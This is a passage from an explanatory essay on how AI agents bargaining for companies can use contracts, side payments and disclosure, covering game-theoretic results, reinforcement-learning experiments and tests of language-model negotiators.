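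The theorem also assumes a single proposer, and it can fail if several players make binding offers at once. Other procedures can do without a single proposer. Tewolde and colleagues had each of their language-model agents draft a contract and then held a vote to choose one. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studied groups whose members must vote unanimously to leave a default option but can promise each other payments that depend on the result. He proved that there is always an agreement that no group of members could profitably abandon, and that every such agreement maximises welfare.

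Removing the proposer doesn't necessarily make the division more equal. In Kavner's example, five agents get a total of 13 from the default and 17 from the alternative. Only the fifth agent prefers the alternative, which would raise its payoff from 3 to 11. It pays three of the others a total of 4, which exactly covers their losses, and keeps 7. It gains 4, the whole surplus, without any special right to make offers.

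Contracts must also allow a large enough penalty for each harmful act. If the operator capped fines at 0.8, an agent that flooded while the other held back would get −0.8, which is better than the −1 it would get by holding back too, so both would still flood. The same would happen if the companies couldn't pay more than 0.8.

Breaches must also be verifiable, and because payments must add up to zero, the evidence has to show who was responsible. Suppose the cluster's log records only how many agents flooded. To deter A, the contract's payments would have to leave company A at least 1 worse off when one agent floods than when neither does. To deter B, the same would have to be true of company B. But whatever one company pays, the other receives, so the payments can't leave both worse off. No formal contract based on this log can therefore make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Payments to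 an outsider would solve the problem, as would destroying money, which Geffner and colleagues allow in their scheme, but neither fits the definition of a formal contract.

Finally, someone has to enforce the payments. In a simulation, code subtracts the fine. If a real operator collected a fine of 1.5 only 60% of the time, the expected fine would be 0.9, and agents would again gain from flooding. To deter flooding, the operator would have to collect the fine more than two-thirds of the time or set a higher one.

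### Training agents to contract

The theorem describes what players do once they have worked out their best strategies. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start out acting more or less at random and gradually repeat whatever has earned them more reward. Such agents have difficulty discovering the benefits of a contract.

In the cluster, if both agents flood half the time at random, each company averages −1.5 without a contract. Adding the fine of 1.5 doesn't change that average, because each company receives as much in fines as it pays, so an untrained agent gains nothing by signing. If the contract also includes a signing payment of 1, accepting it lowers the average to −2.5, and the agent learns to refuse. It then never trains under the contract, where it would have learned to hold back.

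Hughes and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced forced compliance with penalties. Agents that signed a contract had six moves to do what they had promised and lost 1 if they failed. An agent can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by never signing a contract, and not signing is much easier to learn early in training. The researchers therefore made agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to keep discarding chips, and later discovered contracts to exchange them.

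Christoffersen and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two phases. In the first phase, the agents learn to play under randomly chosen contracts. Each contract changes what earns reward, so the agents are in effect learning to pursue many different objectives, which explains the method's name. In the second phase, their behaviour under each contract stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. Because they already play competently under each contract, they can learn that a good contract gets better results than none.

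The researchers tested MOCA on five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents:

| Game | What tempts each agent | What the contract pays or charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting while others cooperate | Defecting |
| Public Goods | Keeping money that would benefit the group more | Contributing too little |
| Harvest | Eating apples where few are left, which slows regrowth | Eating apples in sparse areas |
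| Cleanup | Eating apples while others clean the river the apples depend on | Cleaning |
| Emergency Merge | Driving ahead of an ambulance | Letting the ambulance pass |

They compared it with selfish agents trained separately, with agents that could make gifts, and with a single controller trained to maximise everyone's total reward. In most cases, agents with contracts earned more in total than selfish agents or agents with gifts, and they often came close to what full cooperation could achieve. The exceptions were Public Goods and the two-agent version of Harvest. In Harvest, one reason may be that two agents face less of a dilemma. If the damage from overeating falls equally on everyone, an agent bears half the damage it causes when there are two agents, but only an eighth when there are eight.

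These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also gave the agents a good deal of help by identifying the harmful or helpful act in each game and writing a contract about it. The agents had to decide the size of the payment, whether to sign, and how to behave afterwards. They did not have to work out, for example, that eating apples in sparse areas was the problem. Identifying the harmful act may be the hard part in a real cluster, because the companies may not know which jobs are slowing the machine down.

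### Later work on learned agreements

MOCA seems to depend heavily on that help. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran it on the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the cluster, but without a contract designed for the game. The agents soon fell into mutual defection because MOCA failed to find a contract that both would accept. Zhu and colleagues were comparing MOCA with their own method, so they had less reason to get the best out of MOCA. But their result fits the theory, which guarantees efficiency only if the allowed contracts include a suitable one.

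One method uses promises of actions instead of payments. At each step, every agent proposes an action, then decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all commit, the program carries it out. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely. During training, each agent also considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it, but kept defecting when there was no agreement. They also rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected.

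The method also did well with more players. Zhu and colleagues tested groups of up to ten agents in a game where each contribution is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. With ten agents, a contributor gets back 15 cents of each dollar it puts in, so no agent gains by contributing alone. When training included an extra term that favoured proposals benefiting everyone, the agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time, and most learned to propose contributing.

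Promises of actions should fail where cooperation helps only one side, but repeating the game can sometimes overcome this. Zhu and colleagues tested a game in which one player can take 2 while the other loses 1. If both try to take, or neither does, both get 0. Without a payment, no agreement covering a single round benefits both players. When the researchers let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 a round. A payment of 1.5 from the taker to the other player would give both 0.5 in every round. Taking turns can therefore replace payment, but only if the players expect to meet again and can swap roles, which the owners of an ambulance and a delivery van can't do when only the ambulance has emergencies.

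Another approach is to have an outsider make the payments. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this in the Coin Game, where two players earn 1 for each coin of their own colour and 0.2 for each coin of the other's. Selfish players take every coin they can reach, although their total reward is higher if each leaves the other's coins alone. The researchers trained an outside party to maximise this total by offering the players payments based on their actions. Since a player gives up only 0.2 by leaving a coin that is worth 1 to the other, a small payment can be enough. The outsider has no stake in the coins, so it has no reason to take the surplus, as a player proposing a contract would. However, the players have to trust it to maximise their total reward, and someone has to fund the payments.

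In most of this research, the designers still decide what an agreement can be about. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that agents in earlier work on learned contracts bargained only over a number in a fixed contract, while language-model agents can negotiate the terms themselves.

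## How agents can use contracts to manipulate each other

The guarantee that formal contracts lead to efficient outcomes depends on one agent making a single offer that the others can refuse. On an open platform, every agent might be able to bind its company to a payment without asking anyone. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies two players who can both do this. Even when each player knows the other's payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and enforcement never fails, the outcome can be inefficient, because each player makes the promises that earn it the most, and those may lower their combined payoff.

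Their game has two stages. First, both players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each combination of actions. They then see all the promises and choose their actions. A player can only promise to pay, so it cannot fine the other. It also cannot veto the other's promises, although it can cancel a payment by promising to return the same amount.

### Paying the other side to do all the work

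Suppose each company can buy an upgrade for the shared cluster. One upgrade is worth 4 to each company, a second is worth another 3 to each, and the buyer of an upgrade pays 5. If both buy, each ends up with 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. These are the payoffs of Jackson and Wilkie's main example:

| | B buys | B doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A doesn't buy** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without payments neither buys. But if A is going to buy, B gains only 2 by not buying and costs company A 3. Company A would therefore gladly pay 2 to make B buy, and company B would do the same for A. If each promises the other 2 for buying, the payoffs become:

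| | B buys | B doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **A doesn't buy** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now does at least as well by buying as by not buying, and does better by buying if the other doesn't. So both agents buying is an equilibrium. The economist Guttman proposed payments of this kind in 1978, and later economists extended his idea to other shared goods.

The trouble is that A would rather promise something else. Suppose B still offers 2, but A offers 1.1 for every upgrade that either company buys:

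| | B buys | B doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A doesn't buy** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by not buying, whatever B does. B can see this, so it buys, since it gets 0.1 by buying alone and 0 by not buying. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

A's promise to pay B if A itself buys offsets more than half of the 2 that B is offering, which removes A's reason to buy. Without that promise, A would still want to buy if B didn't, so B could refuse to buy and wait for A to do it.

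### The solo payoff

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could get if it were the only player able to make promises. If a promise leads to a game with several equilibria, they count the one that is worst for the player who made it. In the upgrade game, each company's solo payoff is 3. If B promises nothing, A can offer B slightly more than 1 to buy. B then buys alone, and A gets slightly less than 3.

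They prove that when two players can both make promises, neither can get less than its solo payoff in any equilibrium where the promises aren't random. Suppose company A were getting only 2. A could promise to return whatever B had promised to pay, and also make the offer that earns A almost 3. B's payments and A's repayments would cancel out, leaving only A's offer, so A would gain.

So there is no such equilibrium in which both companies buy and get 2 each. Dividing the money differently wouldn't help, because the companies need 3 each, or 6 in total, and no outcome is worth more than 4. In every equilibrium, the players choose their promises at random, and all of these equilibria are inefficient.

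The outcome is better in the queue game. An agent that floods alone earns 0, but the other company loses 1 by holding back, so the flooder would have to pay at least 1 to keep the other agent holding back. The flooder would then earn at most −1, no better than if both agents held back. If each agent promises to pay the other company 1 if it floods alone, neither can gain by changing its promise. The two solo payoffs add up to −2, the highest possible total. The companies must therefore share the surplus equally, whereas a single proposer would have taken all of it.

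Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, so an operator needs to know the actual payoffs, not just the type of game, to tell whether two-way promises are safe. Jackson and Wilkie also find that promises work when only one side's action affects the other, as when a steel mill's output harms a laundry and the laundry pays the mill to produce less. The danger arises when both sides act and each would like to pay the other to bear the cost.

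### Adding a third player

An efficient outcome is easier to support with three or more players. Suppose company A promises to pay each of the other companies 10 if A doesn't buy an upgrade. If B is the only other company, it can release A from the promise by handing the 10 back, at no net cost. If there is also a company C, B would have to give A 20 to release it but would receive only 10. Releasing A would then cost B 10, which makes A's promise harder to undo.

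Jackson and Wilkie show that players can use promises like this to support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as in some equilibrium of the original game. The third player can be an outsider with no stake in the game who takes no action and only holds the money, like an escrow agent. With such an outsider, the two companies could support an outcome in which both buy upgrades.

This result is limited because every equilibrium of the original game also remains, including the one in which nobody buys. It also assumes that players make their promises separately. If B and C could coordinate, they could return the 20 and then make offers to A as a single player, which would bring back the two-player problem.

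### Refusing money and voiding promises

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that letting agents refuse payments is not enough to solve the problem in the upgrade game. A can refuse everything B offers and promise B 1.5 if B buys alone. B then gets 0.5 by buying and nothing by not buying, so it buys, and A gets 2.5. B can't prevent this by refusing A's money in advance, because the arrangement in which both buy also depends on A having to pay B if only B buys, and B has to accept payment in that case.

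Making acceptance depend on the offers works for two players. B's agent commits to accepting A's money only if A makes exactly the promises that both expect. If A promises anything else, B refuses the money and neither company buys, which leaves A with 0 instead of 2.

Letting the players take turns making promises is less clearly a solution. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns changes little as long as each player can respond to the other's latest promise, because each can still secure its solo payoff. But *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns preserves more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous promises do.

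Geffner and colleagues consider a stronger right, which they call a rollback. After all the promises are public, each player votes on whether to keep them. A single vote against voids every promise, and the players then play the original game. One of their examples shows why a player might want this right. It is a version of the game of Chicken, which we can picture as two delivery vans approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends:

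| | B gives way | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A drives on** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The companies' combined payoff is highest, at 3, if A gives way and B drives on. But suppose A promises to pay company B 20 if that happens. Giving way while B drives on would then leave company A with −19, worse than the −10 from a collision. So A drives on regardless of what B does, and B gives way. Company A gets 2 instead of 1, company B gets 0 instead of 2, and A never has to pay the 20. Any promise above 11 would have the same effect.

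B can use the same trick by promising to pay company A 20 whenever B gives way. If both make their promises at the same time, both vans drive on and each company loses 10.

With a rollback, B can void A's promise and return to the original game. Geffner and colleagues prove that, when players have this right, every efficient division can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that the division leaves each player better off than some equilibrium of the original game.

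They consider the right unrealistic, because a promise isn't really binding if someone else can annul it. That seems too pessimistic for a platform whose operator writes the rules, since the operator could rule that no promise takes effect until everyone has voted.

### Small pledges in rounds

In Geffner and colleagues' main proposal, players make pledges over many rounds and can't cancel them. Each round has a cap on how much each player can pledge for any one outcome. After each round the players vote on whether to continue, and one vote against ends the pledging. The players then act, and all their pledges remain binding.

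Their example is again the game in which two players decide whether to switch to a new arrangement. Both get 0 if they stay and −2 if only one switches. With a cap of 1, A can pledge 1 in each of six rounds, payable if both switch:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's payoff if both switch** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **B's payoff if both switch** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

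They then stop pledging and both switch, for payoffs of 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan along the way, they stop pledging and both stay.

This threat works because of the cap. Without it, A could commit itself to switching by promising B more than 2 if A stayed, and a pledge of slightly more than 1 would then make B switch too, at a loss. Under the cap, A can't do this in one round, because staying earns each player 2 more than switching alone and a pledge of 1 is too small to close that gap. B therefore has time to end the pledging and stay, which leaves A with at most 0.

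Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough cap lets the players in any finite game reach any division of the highest total that gives each of them more than they would get in some equilibrium of the original game. That equilibrium must be robust, meaning that very small changes in the payoffs can't destroy it. In one of their counterexamples, both players get 5 in an equilibrium where each would do equally well by changing its action. One player can break the tie with a tiny pledge and get 9, leaving the other with 2.

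Geffner and colleagues show that players can reach any outcome they all strictly prefer to a robust equilibrium by pledging to destroy money, without paying each other. In the queue game, each agent could pledge in each of three rounds to destroy 0.5 if it floods alone. Flooding alone would then earn −1.5, less than the −1 from holding back, so both could hold back without destroying any money.

### Whether agents would find the efficient equilibrium

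These proofs show that efficient equilibria exist, but not that agents will reach one. The switching game also has an equilibrium in which the agents pledge nothing, end the pledging at once and stay. Many divisions are efficient, and A would prefer one that gives it more than 4.

The threat to stay also becomes harder to believe as the pledges add up. Suppose A votes to stop after four rounds. If both players then switched, they would get 6 and 1, and neither would gain by deviating alone. If both stayed, they would get nothing. In the proof, both stay to punish A for stopping early. Staying is still an equilibrium, so the threat is subgame perfect, but both players would lose by carrying it out. If A expects B to switch regardless, A should stop after four rounds and keep the extra 2.

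Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved convergence, but they think the practical problem is limited. They give explicit instructions for agents to follow and suggest a default division, such as equal shares, when players can't agree. Any player can also end the pledging after the first round, so a bad equilibrium can't be much worse than the original game. These are good reasons for an operator to publish a recommended plan, but weaker reasons to expect agents from different developers to settle on the same plan without one.

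The cap may also have to be very small. The proof doesn't give a useful figure for it, and a smaller cap requires proportionally more rounds. Thousands of rounds would exhaust human negotiators but might take software only seconds. More seriously, the proof assumes the players know each other's payoffs, and Geffner and colleagues leave open whether the method works when they don't.

### Paying for harm withheld

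The right to refuse a deal protects an agent only to the extent that the agent would do well without the deal. Another agent may be able to worsen that no-deal outcome, called the disagreement point.

*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) gives payoffs for the steel mill and the laundry. At full output, the mill earns 1 and the laundry earns nothing. At half output, the mill earns 0.75 and the laundry 0.5, which is the highest total. If the mill has the right to run at full output, the laundry must pay it at least 0.25 to cut back, or 0.375 to split the surplus equally. The laundry pays to avoid harm, but the mill gives up real income in return.

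Now suppose that A can run a job that is worthless to its own company and costs it 10, but slows the cluster enough to cost company B 100. If B believes that the job will run unless it pays, an agreement to stop the job has a surplus of 110. Splitting this equally means that B pays 45. More generally, if a threat would cost c to carry out and would do harm h, the equal split gives the party making the threat

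−c + (c + h)/2 = (h − c)/2.

Threatening is therefore profitable whenever the harm would be greater than the cost of causing it. Each extra dollar of damage that company A can do raises the payment it receives by 50 cents, so A has a reason to invest in the ability to cause damage even if it never causes any.

Ordinarily B could ignore the threat, because A would lose 10 by carrying it out. But A could make the threat credible by signing a contract to pay an outsider 20 if B doesn't pay and A doesn't run the job. A would then lose more by backing down than by running the job. The van's promise of 20 worked the same way, by making the van lose more if it gave way than if it collided. The operator will enforce promises like these if it enforces every promise agents make.

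Jackson and Wilkie let players promise rewards but not threaten violence or theft. They suggest that threats might sometimes help players reach efficient outcomes, but note that threats are more vulnerable to renegotiation than rewards are. When the time comes to inflict the harm, both sides may gain by calling it off. A reward only moves money from one player to another, so no change to it would benefit both.

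B could also commit itself never to pay another agent to refrain from harming it. If A learns of this before making its own commitment, A gains nothing by threatening B. But if both commit at the same moment, the job runs, and A loses 10 and B loses 100, just as the two vans collide when neither can give way.

It is safer to deal with threats through the starting rights. If B may forbid the job, both companies get 0 without a deal and A has nothing to sell. An operator could instead refuse to enforce payments for stopping a job that the agent had no other reason to run. The mill could still be paid to cut its output. But the operator would need to know what the job was worth to A, and A has an incentive to exaggerate.

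### Why the results do not contradict each other

The results differ because the protocols give agents different powers:

| Protocol | Who proposes | Who can veto | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single offer (Christoffersen and colleagues) | One agent | Every other agent | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient, but the proposer takes the surplus |
| Simultaneous promises, two agents (Jackson and Wilkie) | Both | Nobody | Efficiency can fail, and does if the solo payoffs add up to more than the highest total |
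| Simultaneous promises, three or more agents (Jackson and Wilkie) | Everyone | Nobody | An outcome can be an equilibrium if nobody is worse off than in some original equilibrium, but bad equilibria also survive |
| Promises with rollback (Geffner and colleagues) | Everyone | Any agent can void all promises | For each efficient division that improves on an original equilibrium for everyone, some equilibrium produces it |
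| Capped pledges in rounds (Geffner and colleagues) | Everyone, each round | Any agent can stop further pledges but not cancel earlier ones | The same, if the original equilibrium is robust and the cap is small enough |
| Random proposer (Okada) | One agent, drawn by lot each round | Every other agent | An efficient outcome, with the surplus divided according to each agent's chance of proposing |

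A single offer and simultaneous promises lead to different results, even though a selfish agent seems to be in control in both. A contract B has accepted can take money from company B, whereas A's own promises can only take money from company A. In the upgrade game, a single proposer A would offer a contract in which any company that fails to buy pays 3 to the other, and company B also pays company A 2 for signing. Both would then buy, and company A would get 4. With promises alone, A can't charge B for failing to buy, so it does best by paying B to buy while company A doesn't, which earns company A slightly less than 3. B's right to refuse a contract therefore makes A better off too, because it allows B to take on obligations.

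Okada's protocol keeps this advantage without giving all the surplus to one side. Each time an agent refuses an offer, the talks have a small chance of ending. Otherwise, a new draw decides who proposes next. Suppose the companies in the upgrade game are equally likely to propose, and each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks. An agent that refuses can expect an average of 2 if the talks continue, so refusing is worth 90% of 2, or 1.8. The proposer therefore offers 1.8 and keeps 2.2. As the chance of a breakdown shrinks, both payoffs approach 2. If a refusal always ended the talks, the proposer could keep all 4, as in the single-offer protocol. Okada's guarantee assumes that agents bargain the same way each round, whatever happened before. With more than two agents, strategies that depend on past rounds can lead to many other divisions of the surplus.

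Contracts can cause problems even when they require consent. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that negotiated contracts are efficient between two players but can fail among more, because some may stay out of the negotiations and still benefit from what the others agree to. Christoffersen and colleagues warn that when several agents can propose contracts during a long game, an agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by refusing the next.

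An agent may also try to undo a contract after signing it. Suppose the two vans' companies agree that B will pay A 0.5 if A gives way and B drives on, so that each gets 1.5. If A can still promise to pay company B 20 in that case, A will again be committed to driving on, and will get 2. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that bars further contracts between the parties. Another remedy is a contract that splits the total equally in every outcome. For the vans, A would also have to pay B 1 if A drove on and B gave way. Neither company could then get more than 1.5, so neither would gain from making another promise.

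## What private information does to bargaining

Most results so far assume that each agent knows what a deal is worth to the other side. In practice, an agent may know only its own principal's limit, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. When the price depends on the limits the two agents report, each has a reason to misstate its own.

The machine-hour is worth 3 to the company that owns it and 10 to another company. If both agents state these numbers and split the difference, the price is 6.50. If the seller's agent claims that its company needs at least 6, and the buyer's agent believes it, the price rises to 8. The buyer's agent could instead claim that its company can pay at most 5, which would lower the price to 4 if the seller's agent believed it. But if both agents make these claims, the seller's stated minimum is higher than the buyer's stated maximum,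 so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 7.

An agent that slightly exaggerates its limit gets a better price in every deal that still goes through, and loses only the deals in which the two agents' limits were close. So each agent gains by exaggerating somewhat, even though both know that some good deals will fail as a result.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better bargaining procedure might seem able to remove the reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do so without losing some good deals or breaking some other reasonable requirement. In their model, one buyer and one seller bargain over a single item. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, and four conditions hold:

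- The ranges of possible values overlap, so either party might value the item more, and any value within each range can occur.
- Participation is voluntary, so neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- Each party reports whatever serves it best, given how the other behaves.

Under these conditions, no procedure can make the item change hands whenever, and only when, the buyer values it more than the seller does.

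The theorem covers every procedure, including months of haggling between tireless agents. For any procedure and any pair of equilibrium strategies, a neutral program could ask each party for its value in private and then play that party's strategy for it. Lying to the program would help a party only if it could have gained by playing the original game as if it had a different value, which is impossible in equilibrium. Honest reports to some program can therefore produce any result that bargaining can, so it is enough to prove that no such program works.

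The result depends on the first condition. If the hour were always worth at least 5 to the buyer and at most 4 to the seller, a fixed price of 4.50 would produce a deal every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then works perfectly, because neither party can have a value close to the price.

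### Why honesty costs too much

The proof works out how much each party must gain if it is to report honestly. In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (what the item is worth to the seller) are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v gets the item whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v.

A buyer with a value of 0.61 could report 0.60. It would then get the item with probability 0.60 and pay what a buyer with a true value of 0.60 would pay, but the item is worth 0.01 more to it, so its expected gain would be 0.006 higher. Reporting honestly must gain it at least as much, so the 0.61 buyer must expect to gain at least 0.006 more than the 0.60 buyer. Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives v²/2, the least that a buyer with value v must expect to gain. The average of this minimum over all possible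 buyers is 1/6.

By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the parties need an average of 1/3. But efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, because the buyer has the higher value half the time and the gap averages 1/3 in those cases. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, an amount equal to the whole expected gain from trade.

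Without that subsidy, the parties have to give up some trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example the gap between value and cost must average at least 1/2 across the trades that take place. Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average from 1/3 to 1/2 with the least loss of gains from trade, so the best attainable rule drops every trade with a gap below 1/4.

| Rule | When they trade | Chance of trade | Average gain per trade | Expected gain | Share of ideal |
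|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | v is above c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best attainable | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The best rule loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the lost trades are the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure achieves this best result. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.60 offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.40 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.20.

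### What cheaper negotiation leaves untouched

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, shares Krier's hope that AI will greatly reduce the costs of bargaining. He imagines a world of many agents, each holding its principal's private information. The theorem limits what lower bargaining costs can achieve, because it already assumes that communication, delay and enforcement cost nothing. Coase's argument avoids this limit only by assuming that the parties know each other's valuations.

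Competition reduces the loss much more than making messages easier to send. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes economist McAfee's rule for markets with many buyers and sellers. The rule cancels the least valuable trade if necessary and uses that pair's bids to set prices for everyone else. No trader can improve its own price by misreporting, and the market loses at most that one barely worthwhile trade. With only one buyer and one seller, however, the rule can cancel the only possible trade.

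Even ordinary bidding does well in a large enough market. In one calculation for the uniform case, six traders on each side realise 99.31% of the possible gains. The loss is therefore most serious when two parties have nobody else to deal with. Disputes over harm are often like this. If company A's job slows company B's work, B can buy relief only from A.

### How ownership changes the result

The theorem assumes that one party owns the whole item. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) covers the case where several parties own it jointly and want to transfer it to whichever of them values it most. It proves that if the owners' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, this is always possible with equal shares and never possible with a sole owner. With two owners and the uniform values above, it is possible as long as neither owns more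 than about 79%.

A sole owner can only sell, so it always wants to exaggerate how much the asset is worth to it, while an outsider can only buy, so it always wants to understate this. A half-owner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell. If it overstates its value for the asset, it may get more for its half, but it may also pay too much for the other half.

Suppose two companies each own half of a machine. Their agents report values, the higher reporter's company takes the machine, and it pays the other company half the difference between the squares of the two reports. This is what Cramton and colleagues' bidding game amounts to in the uniform case. If the other agent is honest, an agent that reports w wins with probability w. Win or lose, its company in effect pays w²/2 and receives half the square of the other report, which averages 1/6. If the machine is really worth v to its company,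 the company can expect

wv − w²/2 + 1/6.

The company's expected payoff is highest when its report w equals its true value v, so it does best by reporting honestly. An honest report gives it v²/2 + 1/6 on average, which is always more than the v/2 that its half-share is worth. The margin is smallest at v = 1/2, where the company expects 7/24 and its half-share is worth 6/24.

The same rule again needs a subsidy of 1/6 when one company owns the whole machine. If the machine is worth 1 to the owner, the rule gives the owner only 2/3, so it would demand another 1/3 in advance. An outsider to whom the machine is worth 0 expects 1/6 from the rule and would pay no more than that to take part. That leaves a shortfall of 1/6.

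So when values are private, the initial assignment of rights can determine whether the outcome is efficient as well as who gets paid. This matters to an operator with one slot and several applicants. US authorities had proposed allocating mobile-phone licences and airport landing slots by lottery. Cramton and colleagues argue that giving applicants equal shares and then running their bidding game would do better, even if the lottery winner could resell, because a lottery creates a sole owner. Their result suits a machine that the owners could otherwise take turns using. It applies less easily to a right to forbid a job, since the job may benefit one company and only harm the other.

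### What agents could prove to each other

The theorem might not apply to AI agents, because its fourth condition might not hold for them. If an agent could prove its principal's limit, it would no longer be free to report whatever limit suited it.

When agents can prove their private information, they can all come under pressure to do so. Suppose the parties split the surplus if the buyer's agent proves the most it will pay, and the seller otherwise guesses at a price. Buyers with low limits will prove them to avoid a price that is too high. The seller will then take silence as a sign of a high limit, which gives the buyers with the next-lowest limits a reason to prove theirs, and so on until nearly all have. But if the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will charge exactly the proven limit and leave the buyer with none of the surplus. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds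 that, in some equilibria, a party that can prove its private information is worse off than if it could not.

Proving one fact may also reveal others that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. The inspectors who confirmed this would also discover where the country was vulnerable to a sneak attack, so it keeps them out and the war happens. An agent that lets others inspect its instructions to prove its principal's limit takes a similar risk if the instructions also contain the principal's deadline.

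DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. The buyer's agent could commit to revealing its limit for the machine-hour only if the seller's agent has made a matching commitment and both will trade at the midpoint whenever a trade is worthwhile. If either agent commits to anything else, the other reveals nothing and refuses to trade, so neither can gain by holding out. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can make any efficient outcome an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to punish it. This includes efficient trade in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting.

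They describe the result as an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the necessary abilities. An agent would have to show that the code it disclosed controlled its behaviour, without exposing the secrets stored alongside that code. Zhu and colleagues add that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible.

A more basic difficulty, which better engineering would not solve, is that inspecting an agent can show what its principal told it but not whether that was true. A company that expects the other side to read its agent's instructions can write a limit of 6 when its true limit is 3. The theorem then applies to the companies instead of their agents. Disclosure works best when the value depends on something an outsider can check, such as a supplier's invoice or a competing offer.

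Trusted computation has the same limitation. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it, but risks the buyer taking it without paying. Each side sends an agent into a secure area of a computer chip. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the agents bargain, and if either walks away, the chip deletes the session. If the agents and the security are perfect, trade is efficient for ideas within the limits of what the system can protect. This works because the buyer's agent can examine the idea itself. If the two agents only reported what a machine-hour was worth to their companies, secrecy would give them no reason to report truthfully.

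Repeated dealing gives a party some reason not to exploit what it learns. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) finds that a continuing relationship can make restraint in pricing profitable, and that verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from promises, but only for the conduct it covers. But repetition can make agents more guarded. A buyer that pays 8 today reveals that the hour is worth at least 8 to it, so it may refuse a good deal now to avoid higher prices later.

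Current models also don't reliably bargain better when they have accurate information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, comparing pairs of agents that knew only that a profitable price existed with pairs that knew both sides' exact limits. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, knowing the exact limits raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93%. But the deals became much more lopsided, with their average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is an equal split and 0 gives one side everything. When agents could exchange six messages, knowing the exact limits improved overall results, counting both agreement and balance, for seven of the ten models.

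Exact information did more damage in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents that knew only how the traders ranked realised 95% of the possible gains, but those that knew everyone's exact values realised 64%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so worthwhile trades failed. Even when an operator can verify traders' limits, showing them to the agents may not help. In a separate trading game, the agents did better when a neutral model saw the exact values and proposed a trade for both to accept or reject.

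### When an agent gives its principal's limit away

The theorem concerns agents that guard their principal's limit too well, but language models often don't guard it well enough. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded goods for people, each participant first told Claude their asking prices. An agent needs this information to know when to accept, but the other side can use it to take the whole surplus if the agent reveals it.

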